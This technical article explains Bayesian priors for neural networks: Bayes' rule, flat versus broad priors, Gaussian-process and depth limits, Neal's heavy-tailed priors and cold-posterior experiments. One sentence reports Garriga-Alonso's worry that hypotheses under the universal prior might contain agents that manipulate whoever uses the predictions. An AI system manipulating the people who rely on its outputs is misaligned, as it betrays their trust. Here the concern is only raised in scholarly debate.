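# Priors over network weights, priors over objects and agents, and whether a broad prior can replace built-in structure

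## Priors, hypotheses and the dispute over what a prior should describe

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities that a learner gives to hypotheses before seeing any data. Every Bayesian learner needs one because many hypotheses usually fit the same data. Machine learning researchers disagree about which prior to use. Those who apply Bayesian methods to neural networks usually place the prior on the network's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Critics object that nobody holds beliefs about such numbers. Some people would rather state priors about the world, such as that it contains lasting objects or agents with goals. Others reply that a learner with a wide enough range of structured hypotheses will find objects and agents without priors about them, and will need only slightly more data.

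### Bayes' rule and log loss

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis h after the learner has seen data d is

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing d if h were true, and P(h | d) is the posterior. The denominator, P(d), is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities sum to one.

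Griffiths (2024), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, gives the example of someone who looks out of the window in summer and sees grey clouds. The day may be sunny, it may rain, or there may be a forest fire nearby. The update below uses made-up numbers.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of grey clouds | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.070 | 0.226 |
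| Rain | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.232 | 0.748 |
| Forest fire | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 | 0.026 |

The products add up to 0.31, the marginal likelihood, and dividing each product by 0.31 gives the last column. A fire would explain the clouds as well as rain does, but its prior is so low that it remains improbable.

Log loss measures how good such predictions are. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to what happened, measured in bits. The loss is one bit for an event given probability one half, two bits for one quarter, and zero for a certainty. If it does rain, the learner in the example has a loss of 0.42 bits, compared with 1.79 using the prior alone. For a Bayesian learner, the losses over a series of predictions sum to minus the base-2 logarithm of the marginal likelihood of the whole series.

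The three explanations in the table make up the learner's hypothesis class, the set of hypotheses with a prior above zero. Volcanic ash is not in the class, so its prior is zero. Zero times any likelihood is zero, so no amount of evidence could convince this learner that ash was the cause, even if ash were the true cause. Statisticians use the term misspecification when the class contains no true hypothesis.

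The data enter Bayes' rule only through the likelihood. Anything else that leads a learner to favour one hypothesis over another therefore belongs to the prior, and Griffiths identifies it with what machine-learning researchers call inductive bias. It might come from earlier experience, a general preference for simple hypotheses, or innate constraints on which hypotheses the learner considers.

### Why a learner needs preferences

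A prior with no preferences gives every possible function the same probability. Suppose a learner has to predict a yes or a no from 10 binary inputs. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible input patterns. A function is one complete list of answers to them, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, a number with 309 digits. The learner starts with equal probability on each function, then sees the correct answers for 1,000 of the patterns.

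Any function that gets even one of these answers wrong has a likelihood of zero and is ruled out. All the others have a likelihood of one, so they stay equally probable. There are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 of them, one for each way of answering the 24 patterns that the learner has not seen. For each of those 24 patterns, exactly half of the remaining functions answer yes and half answer no, so the learner's probability for yes is still one half. It would be one half even if all 1,000 labels had been yes. The learner's log loss is one bit on every pattern and 1,024 bits in total, the same as for a learner that tosses a coin each time.

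Vidal's *Unbiased Learner* discusses an older, non-Bayesian algorithm that keeps every rule consistent with the examples so far. If the algorithm may consider every possible rule, it has to see every example before it has learned the concept.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) ran a smaller version of this as an experiment, with 7 binary inputs and hence 128 patterns. Their "unbiased learner" was given labels for 64 patterns and picked at random from the roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fitted all of them. It did no better than chance on the other 64 patterns.

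The flat prior is only the extreme case of a more general problem. The machine-learning researchers Gelada and Buckman, in a blog post against Bayesian neural networks as people now use them, consider two functions that both match the training data perfectly. One is the true function, f, and the other, g, goes wrong elsewhere. Both have a likelihood of one, so Bayes' rule reduces to

P(f | d) / P(g | d) = P(f) / P(g)

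Data does not change the relative probability of two functions that fit it equally well. If a prior treats functions that generalise and functions that merely fit as about equally probable, more training examples will not reduce the learner's uncertainty about inputs outside the training set. Gelada and Buckman conclude that "uninformative" priors are not a safe default when the true distribution of problems is unknown.

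Having a preference does not guarantee good learning either. As Mingard and colleagues note, the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory imply that all learners do equally badly when averaged over every possible target function. A preference that helps with some targets must hurt with others. A prior is therefore in effect a bet about which targets will come up, and it is reasonable to ask what the prior should describe.

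### Broad and flat priors

Much of the argument depends on two easily confused properties of a prior: breadth, which is how many hypotheses have a probability above zero, and flatness, which is how evenly the probability is spread over them. The uniform prior on 2¹⁰²⁴ functions is both broad and flat, but only its flatness prevents learning.

For example, a prior could include every function in the class but weight them differently. Half of the prior probability is split evenly among 22 very simple rules: always yes, always no, copy one of the ten inputs, or give the opposite of one of the ten inputs. The other half is spread evenly over all 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, as before. Suppose the true rule is "copy input 3" and the learner has seen 20 labels, enough to eliminate the other 21 simple rules. "Copy input 3" began with a probability of about 1/44 and predicted every label correctly. The flat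 half began with 1/2 but gave those 20 labels a probability of only 2⁻²⁰. The odds in favour of the simple rule are then 2²⁰/22, or about 48,000 to 1, and the learner gives a probability of about 0.99999 to the right answer on each new pattern.

| Prior | Functions in the class | True rule is "copy input 3", after 20 labels | True function has no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat over everything | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 0.5 for the right answer | 0.5 for the right answer |
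| Restricted to the simple rules | 22 | 1 for the right answer | No hypothesis survives the data |
| Broad but uneven | 2¹⁰²⁴ | About 0.99999 for the right answer | About 0.5 once the simple rules are out |

The uneven prior does almost as well as the restricted one where the restriction is right, and it still functions where the restriction is wrong. (The price for this is a few bits at most in the toy case; whether it stays low for realistic hypotheses is a question of its own.)

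Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes the same comparison with curves. A polynomial of order 15 can bend enough to fit a lot of noise, and the usual advice is to use a lower order. Wilson instead keeps all the terms and penalises each coefficient, with a penalty that grows with the power of x it multiplies. The penalty can be, for instance, γʲ times the square of the j-th coefficient, with γ greater than 1. In Bayesian terms, that is a bell-curve prior centred on zero with variance 1/(2γʲ). With γ = 2, the variance falls from 1/4 for the straight-line term to 1/65,536 for the fifteenth power. The polynomial can still use high powers, but only where they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Wilson fitted three problems of differing complexity with a quadratic, an ordinary 15th-order polynomial and the penalised one. Averaged over 100 fits, the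 penalised polynomial did at least as well as both others on every problem and at every training-set size.

Wilson calls this sort of preference a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a restriction that removes hypotheses altogether. The limiting case is Ray Solomonoff's universal prior. It is about as broad as a prior can be, because it covers all computable hypotheses, but it is far from flat, because it gives exponentially more weight to those with shorter programs.

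### Neural networks and their weights

A neural network is a function built from many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, sums the results, adds one more adjustable number, passes the total through a fixed curve, and sends the result to the next layer. The engineer chooses the architecture, meaning the number of units and how they connect. Training then adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error on the training examples. A network with the 10 binary inputs of the earlier example, one layer of 40 units and a single output has 481 adjustable numbers, while large modern networks have billions.

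Ordinary training produces one setting of a network's weights, whereas a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over all possible settings. It starts with a prior over the weights, updates it on the training data to get a posterior, and predicts by averaging the outputs of many settings in proportion to their posterior probability. The spread among those outputs is meant to show how uncertain the network should be, which matters most when data are scarce. According to *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021), the standard prior is an isotropic Gaussian, in which every weight is drawn independently from the same bell curve centered on zero.

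### Weights, objects or breadth

The complaint against weight priors is that they express no belief about the world. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* starts from the standard requirement that a prior should accurately reflect our beliefs about the parameters before we see any data, and says it is unclear whether Gaussian priors do. They seem unlikely to, because the weight from the third input to the seventeenth hidden unit corresponds to nothing outside the network, and few people could say whether 0.4 is a likelier value for it than 1.2. Gelada and Buckman argue that nobody knows the real distribution of classification problems, so practitioners choose an arbitrary prior and hope that the mismatch does not matter. In the online dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, one participant tries to build a prior over functions from a random network, and ends up choosing its width,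 depth and weight distribution based on what has worked in practice.

Not everyone accepts the requirement behind this complaint. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *what is a prior distribution* (2012), disputes the idea that a prior simply represents subjective belief, or even approximates it. Its example is a bathroom scale with a typical error of 0.1 kg, and a prior for the user's true weight centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10,000 kg. Nobody believes that prior, which puts half its probability on negative weights. Yet if the scale reads 70 kg, the prior shifts the estimate by less than a hundred-millionth of a kilogram. The example is fair, but it does not carry over easily to networks. The scale measures the single unknown number directly, whereas no measurement bears on the 24 unseen patterns, so the prior alone determines the predictions for them. Wilson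 makes the stronger defence that a prior over weights implies a prior over functions, and that one should judge the functions. Radford Neal, who began working on Bayesian neural networks some thirty years ago, holds in a comment on the dialogue that priors should capture beliefs, and that a poor result is often a sign that the first attempt did not.

Those who want to replace weight priors propose priors about features of the world, such as objects and agents. A learner might expect a scene to consist of things that move as connected wholes and do not vanish, and expect some of these things to pursue goals. People can at least say whether they believe such statements. Once a learner treats something as an agent, it can infer the agent's goal from a few actions and use it to predict many more. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) makes a strong version of the proposal. It lists "objectness"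 and "agentness" among the priors that humans seem to have at birth, and recommends hard-coding them into general AI systems. Hard-coding them is risky because one of the listed principles is that objects do not act on each other at a distance, and a learner that gave the alternative a probability of zero could never understand magnets. But a structural prior can also be soft, favouring objects and agents over other ways of dividing up a scene without ruling those out.

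Defenders of broad priors accept that the world has this sort of structure but doubt that anyone needs to build it in. In their view, a prior over a great many rich structures already includes some in which objects persist and agents pursue goals. Because these structures predict better than the alternatives, their posterior probability rises quickly, and the learner saves roughly as much data as if someone had supplied the concepts in advance. Griffiths describes a related idea in cognitive science, hierarchical Bayesian models, which learn the prior itself from experience and then need less data for each new problem. Wilson cites some supporting evidence from engineering, in work on molecules, whose properties do not change when they rotate. A network with a soft preference for rotational symmetry often needed very little data to do as well as one with the symmetry built in. But the researchers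 had specified the symmetry beforehand, so the result favours soft preferences over hard ones without showing whether a learner would have found the symmetry from a prior that did not specify it.

"Roughly as much data" is a quantitative claim, and log loss is a natural way to check it. If a broad prior loses only a few dozen bits more than one that includes objects and agents, building them in hardly seems worth the risk of getting them wrong. It may well be worth that risk if the broad prior needs millions more examples. Log loss does not measure the difficulty of search, however. Bayes' rule defines the posterior but gives no method for finding the good hypotheses among an astronomical number of bad ones. No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so any real learner with a broad prior has to approximate, and a built-in concept might help by shortening the search even where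 it saves almost no data.

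## What a prior over network weights says about functions

Each setting of a network's weights makes the network compute one function, so a prior over weights always implies a prior over functions. Radford Neal built much of the early theory of Bayesian neural networks on this fact. In *Priors for Infinite Networks* (1994), he conceded that a prior over connection weights "lacks any direct meaning" and held that the implied prior over functions is what matters. For a small network, one can work out much of this implied prior by hand.

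### From weights to functions

Take a network with one input x, one hidden layer of H units, and one output. It computes

f(x) = b + v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + … + v_H h_H(x), where hⱼ(x) = tanh(aⱼ + uⱼx)

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The weight uⱼ connects the input to hidden unit j, and vⱼ connects that unit to the output. The bias aⱼ is added to the input of hidden unit j, and the bias b is added to the output. Under the usual prior, all 3H + 1 numbers are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. U, A, V and B are the standard deviations of the u's, the a's, the v's and b.

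To sample a function f from the implied prior, one draws all 3H + 1 numbers at random from their prior and puts them into the formula. The prior probability of any set of functions is the total prior probability of the weight settings that compute them. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior over functions whether it is applied to the weights or to the functions directly, because the data depend on the weights only through the function.

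*Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, a set of lecture notes (Neal, 2012), shows the effects of the four standard deviations in plots of random draws from networks with 100 hidden units. U determines how wiggly the functions are, A the range of x over which the wiggles occur, V the size of the variation, and B the vertical offset. So people may well have beliefs about U once they have seen what it does, even though nobody has beliefs about an individual weight such as u₇.

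### Output variance and weight decay

The v's are independent and average zero, so the variance of the output at x is simply a sum:

Var f(x) = B² + H × V² × E[h(x)²]

Here E[h(x)²] is the average square of a hidden unit's output under the prior, which for tanh cannot exceed 1. With B = 1 and V = 4, the standard deviation of the network's output can reach about 4 with one hidden unit, 40 with 100 units and 400 with 10,000. The same prior on each weight therefore implies very different functions at different widths. Neal fixes this by setting V = S/√H for some constant S, so the variance becomes B² + S² × E[h(x)²], which doesn't depend on H.

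The same steps give the covariance between the outputs at two inputs:

Cov(f(x), f(x′)) = B² + S² × E[h(x)h(x′)]

The covariance between the function's values at x and x′ matters more for learning than the variance. If it is large, an observation at x shifts the prediction at x′ a lot, and if it is zero, the observation doesn't change that prediction.

Many engineers use a Gaussian weight prior without thinking of it as one. Weight decay, a standard way to stop a network from fitting noise, adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights to the training error. Suppose the observations y contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, and every weight has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ. Minus the logarithm of the posterior, multiplied by 2s², is then

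sum of (y − f(x))² + (s²/σ²) × sum of w²

plus a constant. Minimising this expression finds the most probable weights. With s = 0.1 and σ = 1 the penalty coefficient is 0.01, and halving σ raises it to 0.04. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, add two related cases: a Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, gives a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, and a flat prior gives no penalty at all.

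If V shrinks with the width, the penalty on the output weights has to grow in proportion to H. Widening the network while keeping the same decay coefficient therefore changes the prior over functions.

### Why a single weight has no fixed meaning

Suppose the network has 10 hidden units. Swapping two of them, along with all their weights, leaves the sum in the formula unchanged. So does reversing the signs of a unit's incoming numbers and outgoing weight, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) and the two reversals cancel. There are 10! = 3,628,800 orderings and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sign combinations, so each function has at least 3,715,891,200 weight settings, apart from special cases such as two identical units.

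The Gaussian prior gives all these settings the same density, and they fit the data equally well, so their posterior densities are also equal, however much data there is. The posterior for v₇ is therefore symmetric around zero and identical to the posterior for v₃. A learner that replaced each weight with its posterior mean would set every v to zero and predict the constant b, even if every setting it averaged fit the data almost perfectly. The hidden unit that does a certain job in one setting has a different number in another, so it makes no sense to ask whether the seventh weight is more likely to be 0.4 or 1.2.

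These symmetries do not distort the prior over functions. If every function has the same number of copies, that number cancels in the ratio of any two functions' prior probabilities.

### The most probable weights and the most probable function

Wolpert observed in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights* (1993) that the most probable weights need not produce the most probable function, which is usually what people want. Weight decay can therefore mislead.

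The smallest example has one weight w, one input, and an output o = tanh(w). Let w have a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1. The most probable weight is 0, which gives an output of 0. But tanh squeezes every weight above 2 into the narrow range of outputs between 0.96 and 1, so probability is concentrated there. Dividing the density over weights by the slope of the curve, 1 − o², gives the density over outputs. It has a dip at 0 and two peaks at about ±0.96, where it is nearly twice as high as at 0.

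With many weights, the slope becomes a determinant. Let J(w) be the absolute value of the determinant of the matrix of derivatives of all the network's outputs with respect to all its weights. It measures how much the functions spread out when the weights vary a little around w. The density of the function is proportional to P(w | d)/J(w), so the most probable function comes from minimising

−ln P(d | w) − ln P(w) + ln J(w)

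The last term is Wolpert's correction. It favors settings with a small J, where considerable changes to the weights hardly alter the function. Such functions need less precise weights and so take fewer bits to describe. Wolpert showed that J is small in some networks where a hidden unit has an outgoing weight of zero, so that its incoming weights can take any value, and in some where several hidden units compute the same thing. He took this as an argument for removing hidden units and sharing weights during training, which engineers were already doing because it worked.

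The correction has awkward limits. The determinant exists only if the network has exactly as many weights as there are output values to specify. If it has fewer, its functions form a thin surface within the space of all functions, and one has to measure density along that surface. The peak also depends on how one writes down the output. In the one-weight example, recording the inverse tanh of o would move it back to zero. (The difficulty disappears when the outputs are yes or no, since each function then has an ordinary probability and not a density.)

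Wolpert also showed that none of this affects the posterior average. Averaging the outputs over weights gives the same prediction as averaging over functions, and in the example both averages are zero before any data. His objection therefore applies to picking a single best weight setting, as weight decay does, but not to Bayesian prediction by averaging.

### Infinite width

Neal argued for letting the width grow on the grounds that real functions are seldom the sum of three tanh curves. With many hidden units a network can approximate almost any function, and a suitable prior can prevent overfitting. As H increases with V = S/√H, the output becomes a sum of more and smaller independent terms. By the central limit theorem, its distribution approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve, as long as each term has finite variance. The outputs at any finite set of inputs likewise approach a joint Gaussian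 distribution. A prior over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is called a Gaussian process. When its mean is zero, the covariance formula given earlier, which statisticians call its kernel, specifies it completely. Other researchers have since extended the result to deep, convolutional and attention-based networks.

The limit makes exact inference simple. Suppose the kernel gives each output a variance of 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the learner observes y = 2 at x. The predicted value at another input x′ is 2k/1.01, where k is the covariance between the outputs at x and x′. This is 1.58 if k is 0.8 and 0.20 if k is 0.1.

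The drawback is that the prior alone determines k, and no data will change it. For a fully connected network, k depends only on the lengths of the two input vectors and the angle between them. Two pictures of a cup in different corners of the frame may have little overlap in their pixels, and their similarity under k is the same after a million labelled pictures as before the first. In this sense the infinite network learns no features. Each hidden unit supplies about 1/H of the variation, so the network can fit the data through tiny changes to a great many output weights, while the hidden units stay as they were under the prior. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, describes them as "individually of no importance". Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, recalls that David MacKay, another pioneer of these methods, asked whether researchers had "thrown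 the baby out with the bath water". If the network has several outputs, their functions are also independent, so data about one don't help predict the others.

The result depends on the weights being independent as well as having finite variance. *Computing with infinite networks* points out that putting a further prior on U or S makes the weights correlated and prevents convergence to a single Gaussian process. The implied prior is instead a mixture of many, and data can shift probability among them. For example, if each input has its own U, the learner can discover that an input is irrelevant. This is a limited form of feature learning, since it can adjust only the few quantities that the designer chose not to fix.

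### Infinite depth

Depth causes a different problem. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) tracked the correlation c between the signals that two inputs produce in each layer of a very wide random network. If c is close to 1, each layer multiplies the gap 1 − c by roughly the same factor, χ, which increases with the variance of the weights.

With χ = 0.9, a gap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.0005 after 50 layers, so every function drawn from the prior is nearly constant. With χ = 1.1, a gap of only 0.001 grows to more than 0.1 after 50 layers. The correlation eventually settles at the same value below 1 for all pairs of inputs, however close they started. According to *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Large Depth Limit* (2019), the functions in this chaotic regime become discontinuous everywhere.

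Mingard and colleagues worked out that, in the chaotic case, the common correlation falls to zero as the weight variance increases, and the prior over yes-or-no functions approaches a uniform one. A learner with that prior does no better than tossing a coin, as in the earlier example.

At χ = 1, known as the edge of chaos, the correlation still tends to 1, but more slowly, so differences between inputs persist through more layers. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) describes another failure, in which the outputs shrink to zero if the network has no biases and the weight variance is low enough.

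All these results let the width go to infinity before the depth, and the order matters. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) instead lets both grow together at a fixed ratio of depth to width, using simplified networks with linear units. A ratio near zero gives the Gaussian limit. A somewhat larger but still small ratio gives a usable prior that is slightly non-Gaussian, while a very large ratio makes the outputs vary so much from draw to draw that the network is unusable. Describing a network as infinitely wide and infinitely deep therefore does not specify a prior unless the ratio is also given.

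### Garriga-Alonso's argument

In the 2023 dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had earlier helped extend the Gaussian-process limit to convolutional networks, uses these limits to argue against Bayesian methods. Garriga-Alonso takes an apparently simple task, learning a function from one number to another, and looks for a prior that isn't arbitrary.

The universal prior is the obvious principled candidate, but no computer can calculate it. Garriga-Alonso also worries that many of the programs that fit the data might contain agents trying to manipulate whoever uses the predictions. The practical alternative is a neural network with random weights, but any particular width or depth would be arbitrary. Making both infinite removes the hidden features and stops the output from depending on the input. That leaves some arbitrary distribution over widths, such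 as a geometric one. The weights also need a distribution, and Garriga-Alonso writes of the standard Gaussian that "our best evidence says that this sucks". The resulting prior is supposed to express beliefs, but it consists largely of choices that people made because they worked.

A commenter replies that computability is irrelevant for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power, who could just use the universal prior. This is a fair defence of the ideal, but it does not help anyone who has to run a program.

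Garriga-Alonso also objects that any chosen distribution gives most hypotheses such tiny probabilities that the learner can never reach them. This objection is weaker. At most 1,000 hypotheses can each have a probability above 1/1,000, so every prior over a large class gives most of its members very little probability. The learner can still reach a hypothesis with a small prior. If a hypothesis starts at odds of one to a million against a rival, it overtakes the rival after 20 observations to which it assigns twice the probability that the rival does.

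The point about arbitrary choices is harder to dismiss, but its strength depends on how the prior was tuned. If a certain weight variance has given good predictions on a hundred earlier problems, that is evidence about the kinds of function that occur in practice, and a prior for the next problem may reasonably use it. But trying twenty priors on one dataset and reporting the best uses the same data both to choose the prior and to compute the posterior, which will then be too confident.

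### Neal's reply

Neal, replying in the comments, agrees that the Gaussian-process limit is not what many people had hoped for, and recommends using priors with infinite variance, as he had in the 1990s. His standard example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that its variance is infinite. Its width must shrink as 1/H, rather than the Gaussian's 1/√H, for the output to have a sensible limit.

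The difference appears in the number of hidden units that matter individually. The table gives the expected number of output weights with absolute value greater than 0.5.

| Hidden units | Gaussian, standard deviation 1/√H | Cauchy, width 1/H |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.00006 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | Effectively 0 | 1.3 |

A wide Gaussian network has almost no large output weights, but a wide Cauchy network is still likely to have one or two, along with many small ones. A single hidden unit can therefore substantially affect the function, and conditioning on data can raise the probability of weights that make such a unit respond to a useful feature. Neal adds that several outputs can share the feature if the weights leaving the same hidden unit depend on one another.

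Der and Lee (2005), in *Beyond Gaussian Processes*, proved that such networks converge to stable processes, a family that includes Gaussian processes. Computation is the main obstacle. In 2022 Neal saw no feasible way to calculate directly with the infinite limit, so he had to simulate finite networks. Since then, *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks under Weights with Unbounded Variance* (2023) has addressed inference for networks with one hidden layer, and *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (2024) has addressed it for deeper ones. In deeper networks the kernel is random, so the learner can update it.

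With a heavy-tailed prior over its weights, a network can keep its hidden features even at infinite width. Someone still has to make an arbitrary choice about how heavy the tails should be. One of Neal's demonstrations uses a Cauchy distribution and another uses an even heavier-tailed one. But people can discuss this choice in concrete terms, because it determines how far a few features dominate the function.

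In the other half of his reply, Neal describes a method. The modeller starts with a prior that seems to capture the relevant beliefs, gathers data, computes the posterior, and checks whether the results make sense. If they do not, either the prior did not express the modeller's beliefs or the computation was inadequate, and the modeller fixes whichever was at fault. Bayesian theory does not require testing on held-out data, but Neal recommends it because people make mistakes and computers are limited.

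Part of this checking needs no data. Someone modelling the temperature over a day can draw twenty functions from the prior. If the functions jump up and down by 30 degrees every few minutes, U is too large. The modeller can then correct the prior over weights using only a belief about temperatures.

### Do uninterpretable weights make a bad prior?

The parameters of a prior can be mixed into combinations that are harder to interpret without changing any predictions. For example, a prior over straight lines, y = px + q, might give the slope p and the intercept q independent Gaussian priors with standard deviation 1. We can replace p and q with r = 0.6p + 0.8q and t = −0.8p + 0.6q. Few people have any intuition for what r represents, but r and t are also independent Gaussians with standard deviation 1, and they imply exactly the same prior over lines.

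A prior can have meaningful parameters and still be a bad one. The uniform prior over yes-or-no functions of 10 binary inputs has 1,024 parameters, each of which is the answer for one input pattern. These answers are independent under the prior, so observing some of them gives no information about the rest.

A Gaussian prior over weights implies a reasonable prior over smooth curves in Neal's network, which has a single hidden layer, but a useless prior over functions in a chaotic 1,000-layer network. The weights are equally hard to interpret in both networks, so that cannot explain the difference.

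The complaint still holds in a weaker form, because people who cannot interpret the weights may make assumptions without noticing. Fortuin warns that the standard Gaussian is far from uninformative. With a million weights of standard deviation 1, the weight vector almost certainly has a length between 997 and 1,003. This is harmless in itself, but it can have consequences for functions. In a wide network with one hidden layer, the sum of the squared output weights is almost certain to be close to S², so the prior nearly fixes the scale of the outputs. A modeller who sets S = 4 by habit has given very low probability to functions whose values run into the hundreds. A modeller who notices this assumption can remove it with a prior over S that spans several orders of magnitude.

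Other knowledge is hard to express through weights even when the modeller is fully aware of it. Neal (1994) admitted in his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, that the prior over parameters "has no obvious relation to our prior knowledge". For example, an engineer may know that electricity demand roughly repeats every 24 hours. This is easy to state as a property of functions, that f(x + 24) is close to f(x), but no choice of U, A, V and B will express it.

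## Tests of weight priors, and the case for keeping them

A Gaussian prior over weights can imply a sensible prior over functions, but only experiments can show whether it does so in the networks people use. Researchers usually test this by approximating the posterior and measuring how well it predicts new data. In one such test in 2020, the networks predicted better when the researchers deliberately used the wrong posterior.

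### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, raised the product of likelihood and prior to a power:

P_T(w | d) ∝ (P(d | w) × P(w))^(1/T)

T is the temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a lower T gives a "cold" posterior, which concentrates more on the most probable weight settings. If one setting has three times the posterior density of another at T = 1, it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times the density at T = 0.1. Setting T = 0.1 is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and, for a Gaussian prior, cutting the prior variance to a tenth. At T = 0 only the most probable setting remains, which is the one that training with weight decay is meant to find.

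They tested this on two tasks. ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, sorted the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and another network sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Nobody can compute these posteriors exactly, so they drew samples using a noisy walk through weight space that tends towards weights with high posterior density. On both tasks, averaging over samples at T = 1 gave worse predictions than a single network trained normally. For the photographs, temperatures below 0.1 were clearly better, and even T = 0.0001 beat both T = 1 and the single network. For the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

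Other researchers had used cold posteriors for years, sometimes by accident. Wenzel and colleagues traced one case from 2016 to a programming mistake that set T to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples, T would be about 0.0045.

If the data came from the assumed prior and likelihood, and the computation were exact, no temperature could do better on average than T = 1. So when a cold posterior does better, that points to a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the computation.

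### Prior, likelihood or computation

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the standard Gaussian prior contributed to the cold posterior effect. They drew random networks from this prior and ran the CIFAR-10 training photographs through each one. A typical network assigned nearly all the photographs to the same few classes, which no one would expect before seeing the labels. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the cold posterior effect. In a separate experiment with simpler networks, the deeper and wider ones needed lower temperatures.

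The likelihood may also be wrong, for example because of data augmentation. Engineers often flip or shift each photograph at random during training, so the network learns from many versions of it, but the likelihood counts them as one observation. If the extra versions carry information, the ordinary posterior gives the data too little weight, and cooling restores some of it. Wenzel and colleagues still found the effect in a ResNet trained without such techniques, though they described that experiment as "slightly inconclusive".

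Laurence Aitchison suggested that the likelihood is also wrong because it ignores how people select data. Suppose a photograph enters a dataset only if three people independently give it the same label. If a network gives that label a probability of 0.8, the probability that all three agree on it is 0.8³ = 0.51. Using 0.8 instead understates the evidence, and cubing the probability is equivalent to applying a temperature of one third to the likelihood. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), this curation explains only part of the cold posterior effect.

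To check the computation, Wenzel and colleagues generated artificial data from small random networks, so that T = 1 had to be the best temperature. Their sampler did best at T = 1 and agreed with a more exact method. This supports the sampler's accuracy on networks with ten units per layer, but it is weaker evidence for its accuracy on ResNet-20.

### Priors modelled on trained weights

If the Gaussian prior causes the effect, a better prior should remove it. Few people know what the weights should look like, so Vincent Fortuin, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, looked at the weights that ordinary training produces. They trained without weight decay because it acts as a Gaussian prior and would have shaped the results.

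In a fully connected network with 100 units per layer, trained on handwritten digits, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian and fit a Laplace distribution reasonably well. In convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights called filters across the image, neighbouring weights in a 3 × 3 filter tended to have similar values. In ResNet-20, these correlations became stronger in later layers, while the tails became less heavy.

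The team then built both patterns into priors. In the correlated prior, the correlation between two weights in a filter was e^(−distance), which is 0.37 for adjacent weights and 0.06 for those in opposite corners. They ran the sampler five times for every combination of prior, temperature, network and dataset, with 2,700 passes through the data per run.

| Network | New prior | Predictions compared with the standard Gaussian | Cold posterior effect |
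|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Heavy-tailed | Better in almost all cases | Gone or reversed |
| Small convolutional | Heavy-tailed | Similar at T = 1, worse when cold | Gone |
| Small convolutional | Correlated Gaussian | Slightly better | Largely unchanged |
| ResNet-20 | Correlated Gaussian | Better, mainly at low temperatures | Slightly larger |

The second row shows that the cold posterior effect can be misleading as a score for priors. The effect went away there because the cold predictions got worse, while the predictions at T = 1 hardly changed. Heavy-tailed priors also helped little or not at all on a set of standard regression problems. When the team turned off data augmentation for ResNet-20, the cold posterior effect almost disappeared with the same prior. A bad prior is therefore a good explanation for the effect in the fully connected networks, but augmentation looks more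 important in the larger ResNet-20.

### An attempt to sample the true posterior

These experiments used samplers that use only a small batch of data at each step, which introduces errors. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with the full training set at every step. This method treats the current weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and lets it slide over a surface that is lowest where the posterior density is highest. After many small steps, the method accepts or rejects the new position using a rule that corrects for the errors those steps introduce. A long enough run visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability.

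The experiment took an enormous amount of computation. Each sample for CIFAR-10 took 70,248 steps, and each step required a pass through 40,960 photographs. The team ran three chains, or independent walks, discarding the first 50 samples from each and keeping the next 240. That comes to about 61 million passes through the data, whereas Wenzel and colleagues had used 200 to train a single network. The work ran on 512 of Google's specialised chips.

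The table gives the percentage of photographs that each method classified correctly. The corrupted photographs had noise, blur and other damage that was absent from the training data.

| Method | Ordinary test photographs | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, T = 1 | 89.6 | 70.9 |
| One network, ordinary training | 83.4 | 71.0 |
| Average of 50 separately trained networks | 88.5 | 77.0 |
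| Small-batch sampling (Langevin dynamics) | 89.3 | 78.8 |

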